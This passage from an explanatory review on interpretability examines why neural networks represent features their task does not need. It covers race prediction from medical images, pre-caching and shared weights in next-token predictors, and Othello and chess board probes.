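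A larger output alone would not have shown recovery. These networks represented B and another feature, A, in opposite directions along the same axis. Taking the absolute value of the hidden score also made the output larger, but the output responded more strongly to A than to B, and the ranking fell to 0.159.

The fixed encoder guaranteed that the hidden layer would keep its information about B. When the encoder was also trained, at the same rate as the output weights, B's contribution to the hidden layer fell to about 1% of its original size. Restoring the bias then gave a ranking score of 0.501, no better than guessing, and a linear probe scored 0.511. A more flexible probe still reached 0.722, but adding slight noise to the activations reduced this to 0.502.

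The researchers traced this suppression to the other 15 outputs. They took networks with a silent B output and trained only those 15. B's contribution shrank just as much, although no loss applied to its own output. When they repeated the training with B absent from the inputs, its contribution did not change.

Since B is independent of the other features, it can't help to predict them, but it can disturb their reconstructions. Under simplifying assumptions, Samanta and colleagues proved that this disturbance adds

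(σ²/n) vᵀHv

to the loss, where σ² is the variance of B, n the number of outputs, v the direction in which B enters the hidden layer, and H a matrix that measures how strongly each direction affects the other outputs. Gradient descent shrinks the parts of v that affect those outputs and leaves the rest alone.

This is direct evidence that training can suppress a task-irrelevant feature, because B carries no information about the 15 targets. The output weights can cancel B in the wider layers that Braun and colleagues analyzed, but they have little room to do so with only four hidden units. However, the networks are tiny, and even among them the bias-recovery results varied with design. With an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias gave a ranking of only 0.538.

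### Race in medical images

The difference between representing a feature and using it has practical consequences in medical imaging. Doctors generally can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports on networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Their AUC, a ranking score, was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, including on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

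The researchers found no single cue that explained these scores. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached at most 0.65. Race was about as predictable in patients whose X-rays showed no disease. The models could usually predict race almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole image, and adding noise reduced the AUC only to between 0.74 and 0.80. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

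The finding may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, and these predictions generalized to another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly. The experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differed between patient groups.

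These studies trained networks to predict race, so they show that the images contain information about race, but not whether a network trained to detect disease represents or uses it. Gichoya and colleagues raise the possibility that diagnostic networks recognise race and that this causes unequal performance. They cite Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, whose networks wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients.

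A network's error rates can differ between racial groups even if it doesn't use race. Suppose a network reports disease when a score exceeds 1, and neither the score nor the threshold takes race into account. Suppose also that the scores of sick patients in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average is 2 in one group and 1.5 in another, perhaps because the second group gets scans at an earlier stage of illness, the network misses 16% of cases in the first group and 31% in the second.

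*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) examines the diagnostic networks themselves, using two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Decoding race from such a network with a probe is only a first step, because race is partly predictable from the diagnoses. In MIMIC-CXR, Gichoya and colleagues could predict race from the diagnoses alone with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.61, so a probe would beat chance even on a hidden layer that contained only the diagnoses. A higher score would still need to be compared with a probe's score on an untrained network.

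Gichoya and colleagues discuss a smaller study that predicted race from 1,296 patients' X-rays with an AUC of only 0.66. Its networks were pretrained on other X-ray collections, and only their final layers were adjusted to the new images. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the pretraining may have degraded performance. If the frozen layers had lost some information about race, that would also lower the score, as would the small sample.

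Izmailov and colleagues tried refitting on a different shortcut in chest X-rays. They studied networks that detect a collapsed lung, and most of the positive images in their collection show a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. Refitting on balanced images often brought little improvement. They take this as a sign that the original output layer already weighted the features well, but a hidden layer that lacked the signs of the disease itself could give the same result.

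Amnesic probing, with both of Elazar and colleagues' controls, could test more directly whether a diagnosis depends on race. If deleting race from the network's representations changed its diagnoses, and giving the patient's race back did not restore them, the deletion had probably removed signs of disease that correlate with race.

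## Language models and features the next token does not need

A network that classifies X-rays makes one prediction per image, so it is clear which prediction a feature must help with. A language model makes a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word). Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that follows.

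A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each position in the text. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier positions, but not later ones, and then processes each position separately with the same weights. The model predicts each next token from the final activations at the current position, so one might expect those activations to hold only what helps with that prediction.

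Transformers often represent features that they don't need to predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) examines why. The paper calls a feature useless for the next token if some optimal predictor of that token does not use it. This is broader than "task-irrelevant", because a redundant feature also qualifies. The definition also applies to one position at a time, so a feature that is useless at one position can be useful at the next.

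### Three sources of gradient

Consider a single activation at one position. The training loss can shape it in three ways:

- **Direct learning:** the activation affects the prediction at its own position.
- **Pre-caching:** later positions read the activation through attention, so it affects their predictions.
- **Circuit sharing:** other activations need certain weights, and because the same weights operate at every position, training them changes this activation too.

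A network with one shared weight, w, and two positions shows all three. Let the activations be h₁ = wx₁ and h₂ = wx₂, and let the outputs be ch₁ at the first position and h₂ + ah₁ at the second, where a is the strength of attention. If e₁ and e₂ are the slopes of the loss with respect to the two outputs, the gradient on w is

ce₁x₁ + ae₂x₁ + e₂x₂.

For h₁, these terms are the direct, pre-cached and shared parts. If h₁ is useless for the first prediction, c can be zero and the direct part disappears, but the second prediction still trains w. Even if a is also zero, so that nothing uses h₁, training w to improve h₂ still changes h₁.

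Rofin and colleagues proved that the three parts always add up to the whole gradient. They also trained networks with some of these parts switched off. They removed pre-caching with myopic training, which lets each position read earlier activations but stops its loss from changing how the network computes them. They removed sharing between two stretches of text by giving each stretch its own weights.

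### A value that is rarely needed

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced myopic training and the term pre-caching. In the paper's artificial task, every position receives a random number x and a switch. The correct output is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions when it is on. A two-layer transformer can do this if each position computes its own sine in the first layer, which its own output doesn't need, and the second layer adds up the sines from the ten previous positions.

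When the switch was on only 1% of the time, about 90% of the sines (0.99¹⁰) were not needed at any later position. The network still computed them under ordinary training, and a linear probe could read them from the first layer. The probe could not have recovered them from x alone, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship. The loss was 0.096 with ordinary training and 1.10 with myopic training, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1.26. An occasional benefit to a later prediction is therefore enough to make a network compute a feature everywhere.

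### The Majority task

In the Majority task of Rofin and colleagues, each sequence starts with ten random letters from a set of three, followed by ten copies of the most frequent one (if there is a tie, the copies are drawn from the tied letters). The feature of interest is the most frequent letter so far. It doesn't help the network predict the next random letter, since all three are equally likely. It becomes useful at the tenth position, where the network has to predict the first copy.

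In a harder version, Conditioned Majority, the copied letter is the one that most often came straight after an A. A two-layer network can solve this by marking, at each position, whether the previous letter was an A, and then counting the letters at the marked positions. The researchers trained two-layer transformers from ten random starts and measured accuracy on the first copied letter:

| Task | Ordinary training | No sharing | No pre-caching | Neither |
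|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Conditioned Majority | 99% | 100% | 76% | 76% |

The feature that marks the previous letter as an A doesn't help the prediction at its own position, so networks without pre-caching didn't learn it and failed the harder task.

In both tasks, probes decoded the useless feature worst from networks with neither pre-caching nor sharing, and restoring either one improved the decoding. The networks with neither are the most informative about irrelevant features, because the weights that process their random letters never receive a gradient from any prediction that the most frequent letter could improve. For those weights, the feature is strictly task-irrelevant. Its poor decodability suggests that training does little to build a feature that improves no prediction, though only a comparison with untrained weights could show whether training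 does anything to build it.

With ordinary training on Majority, the gradient that built the feature among the random letters came mostly from sharing weights across positions. No later prediction depends on which letter was ahead after five, because the network can count all the letters at the tenth position. The weights that do this counting also operate at the fifth position, so the network computes the feature there even though it helps with neither the next prediction nor any later one.

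### The Othello board

The best-known example of a language model learning more than next-token prediction seems to require involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as "D3, E3", without the board or the rules. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93% to 0.01%.

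A probe with one hidden layer could read whether each square was black, white or empty with an error of 1.7%. The error was 26.2% on a network with random weights, so training had made the board much easier to read. The network also used its representation of the board to predict moves. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe read one disc as a different colour, the predicted moves nearly matched the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change.

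Linear probes did much worse, with errors above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) resolved this by relabelling the discs. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains that the board is linearly decodable if each disc is labelled as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. Working out a disc's colour from its owner also requires knowing whose turn it is, and combining the two is an XOR problem, which a linear probe cannot solve.

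But many discs don't affect the next move. Rofin and colleagues called an occupied square useful if switching its owner would change which moves are legal, and useless otherwise. They trained a smaller, six-layer network on about five million random games. Linear probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones in every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

To find out where each representation came from, they repeated the training run exactly, with the same starting weights and the same order of games. At every step, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the activations, along the probe's direction, towards their final values. The totals have these 95% confidence intervals:

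| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and sharing are both positive. Sharing makes up most of the total, with an interval centred on 6.4, compared with 1.8 for pre-caching. The weights that track a disc when it matters seem to keep tracking it when it doesn't. The direct part accounts for almost all of the difference between useful and useless squares.

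These intervals come from a single training run, so they don't measure variation between runs. The gap between the two direct intervals is also very small. To limit computation, the researchers measured only the 16 central squares at every fourth move, and the results varied considerably during a game. The explanation is plausible and fits the Majority results, but the sizes of the three parts are uncertain.

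### How sound is the network's board?

The difference between useful and useless squares is relevant to a dispute about whether such networks really represent the game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence for a learned model of the board than earlier work provided.

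Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested the predictions instead of the activations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, a sound model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should allow the continuations that tell the boards apart. They applied these tests to the networks of Li and colleagues, one trained on random games and the other on championship games:

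| Training games | Same board, same continuations | Different boards, precision | Different boards, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games nearly passed and only the championship network failed, although Rofin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the Othello network's board is fragile. When the researchers gave each move a 10% chance of being replaced with another legal one, the championship network completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the other network. Championship players rarely make bad moves, so that network's training games included few of the boards that follow them.

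Networks trained on random games did less well in a later test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on 100 labeled examples, and checked how they labeled other sequences. A network that relies on the board should treat different boards differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but 0.458 at distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves. Four other kinds of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, the incorrect boards it produced often had the same legal moves as the correct ones.

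Learning to predict moves even made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. It scored 0.62 overall, compared with 0.84 for a transformer that started the labeling task from random weights. Although this looks like suppression of distinctions that the next token doesn't need, the same training made it easier to learn which player had more discs, raising accuracy from 75% to 96%. Every disc counts equally towards that answer, whether or not it affects the next move. The network had therefore kept a good deal of information about useless squares, even though it didn't readily generalise from it.

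The results are compatible if the network represents the whole board but represents the squares that matter for the next move more reliably. Li and colleagues' interventions also suggest this. In the network trained on random games, changing a disc affected a predicted move mainly if that disc helped make the move legal.

A chess study found less evidence that networks use the features a probe can decode. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games and tested them against opponents that tried to provoke illegal moves. One opponent chose moves that made the board decoded by a linear probe from the network's last layer as wrong as possible. This opponent should succeed often if the network uses that board to choose moves. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54% of games,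 compared with 67% for an opponent playing at random and 97% for one that directly maximised the probability of an illegal reply. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their networks. However, they probed only the last layer, so the networks may still use a board representation in earlier layers.

### Syntax and story position

To test whether pre-caching matters for ordinary text, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on 64-token excerpts from simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Yet probes decoded parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from both networks, and the direct part of the gradient contributed more to these features than pre-caching did. Syntax is evidently useful enough for predicting the next word that the network learns it without a training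 signal from later words.

By contrast, pre-caching contributed more than direct learning to the feature for a token's position in the full story in the two middle layers. Each excerpt started at a random point, so the network had to infer this position from the text.

The benefit of pre-caching varies a lot between studies. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a much larger network, on web text, myopic training raised the loss only from 3.28 to 3.40. The loss was 5.33 when the network had no access to earlier positions. They concluded that small language models mostly leave "breadcrumbs", meaning that features that help with the present token also happen to help with later ones. In a further experiment with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training hurt performance more as size increased. Size can't explain why it hurt the tiny story network far more than GPT-2, so the text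 or the details of training must matter too.

### Features of a pretrained model

Repeating the training of a large model is too expensive, so for Gemma 2, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues used a cheaper measure. They started from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They deleted one feature at a time, at a token where it was strongly active, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. The ratio

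Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

is high for a feature that mainly serves later tokens.

Among 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to over 13,000. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. One feature with a very low Q responded to the article "An", while the feature with the highest Q responded to terms that define classes and methods in code. A program's structure can constrain much later tokens, so code features are a plausible place to find pre-caching. But Q describes what a feature does in the finished model. It doesn't identify which part of the gradient created the feature, and it doesn't account for sharing.

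The researchers fitted a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The map relied less on features with a high Q than on those with a low Q, although one might expect the opposite. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives an example of a later word that helps to predict the next token. Some Qwen-3 models have a feature for a planned word such as "accountant", which makes them write "an" instead of "a". This ability to plan grew with model size, but even large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhymes.

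The task also affects how far ahead the information in the activations extends. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the activations mostly carried information about the next few tokens on one artificial task, but about much later tokens on another that required working further ahead.

As in other networks, the features that can be decoded from a language model are not always the ones that determine its output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down into features a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in a larger Gemma model. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27% of answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%.

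### Where the task ends

Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on which predictions count as part of the task. A disc in the corner of an Othello board may have no effect on the next move but make another move legal ten turns later. The network trains on every move of every game, so keeping track of the disc lowers its loss.

A language model can benefit from features it doesn't need for the next token whenever that token reveals only part of the situation. Suppose two hidden states of a process give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for the one after. A network that represented the two states identically would predict the next symbol just as well but the following one worse. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on processes with hidden states and found that the activations linearly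 represented the probabilities of those states, including information about the whole future.

A network's features can also come from an earlier training run. Pretrained word vectors carry information about tense into a network whose task doesn't need it. When a network favors one feature over another during fine-tuning, that may be because pretraining made the favored feature stronger.

If the task is the whole training objective, most of these features are relevant, because the sines, the marks after an A and the Othello discs all help with some prediction. Networks still represent a feature less well where it doesn't help with the immediate prediction, even if it helps later. Shared weights can also produce a feature at positions where it doesn't help with any prediction, as with the most frequent letter after five random ones. They may also be why the image networks in the bird game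 extracted the distracting directions, since a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere in the picture.

Judging relevance by the whole training objective, rather than by the next token alone, changes less for the experiments with coloured shapes. Those networks made one prediction per image, so a random colour could not help with any other prediction. A network trained to predict the same images pixel by pixel would need colour constantly. Language models resemble that network because they are trained to predict nearly every token they read, so few properties of a text are irrelevant to the whole objective.

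In the Concept Energy results of Wang and colleagues, the loss became less sensitive to some features that stayed decodable. For most of these features, the sensitivity fell but remained above the control. Concept Energy also measures only how a position's activations affect the loss at that same position. A feature that the model keeps for later tokens, or computes because of shared weights, could therefore score low and still result from the training objective.

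A trace of training itself may be the closest thing to a feature that helps predict no token. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model in six stages, each on different data, and compared its average activations for material from each stage. The six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. The direction from the sixth stage to the fifth was enough to order the earlier stages too. If the material was divided among the stages at random, its order could not have helped predict any token in it. In that case, the order is decodable because training left a mark, perhaps in how strongly the model responds to recently seen material, and not because the loss rewarded representing it. But training order is a property of the network's history, not of the text, so the result doesn't show that a model would strengthen its representation of a random property of its input.
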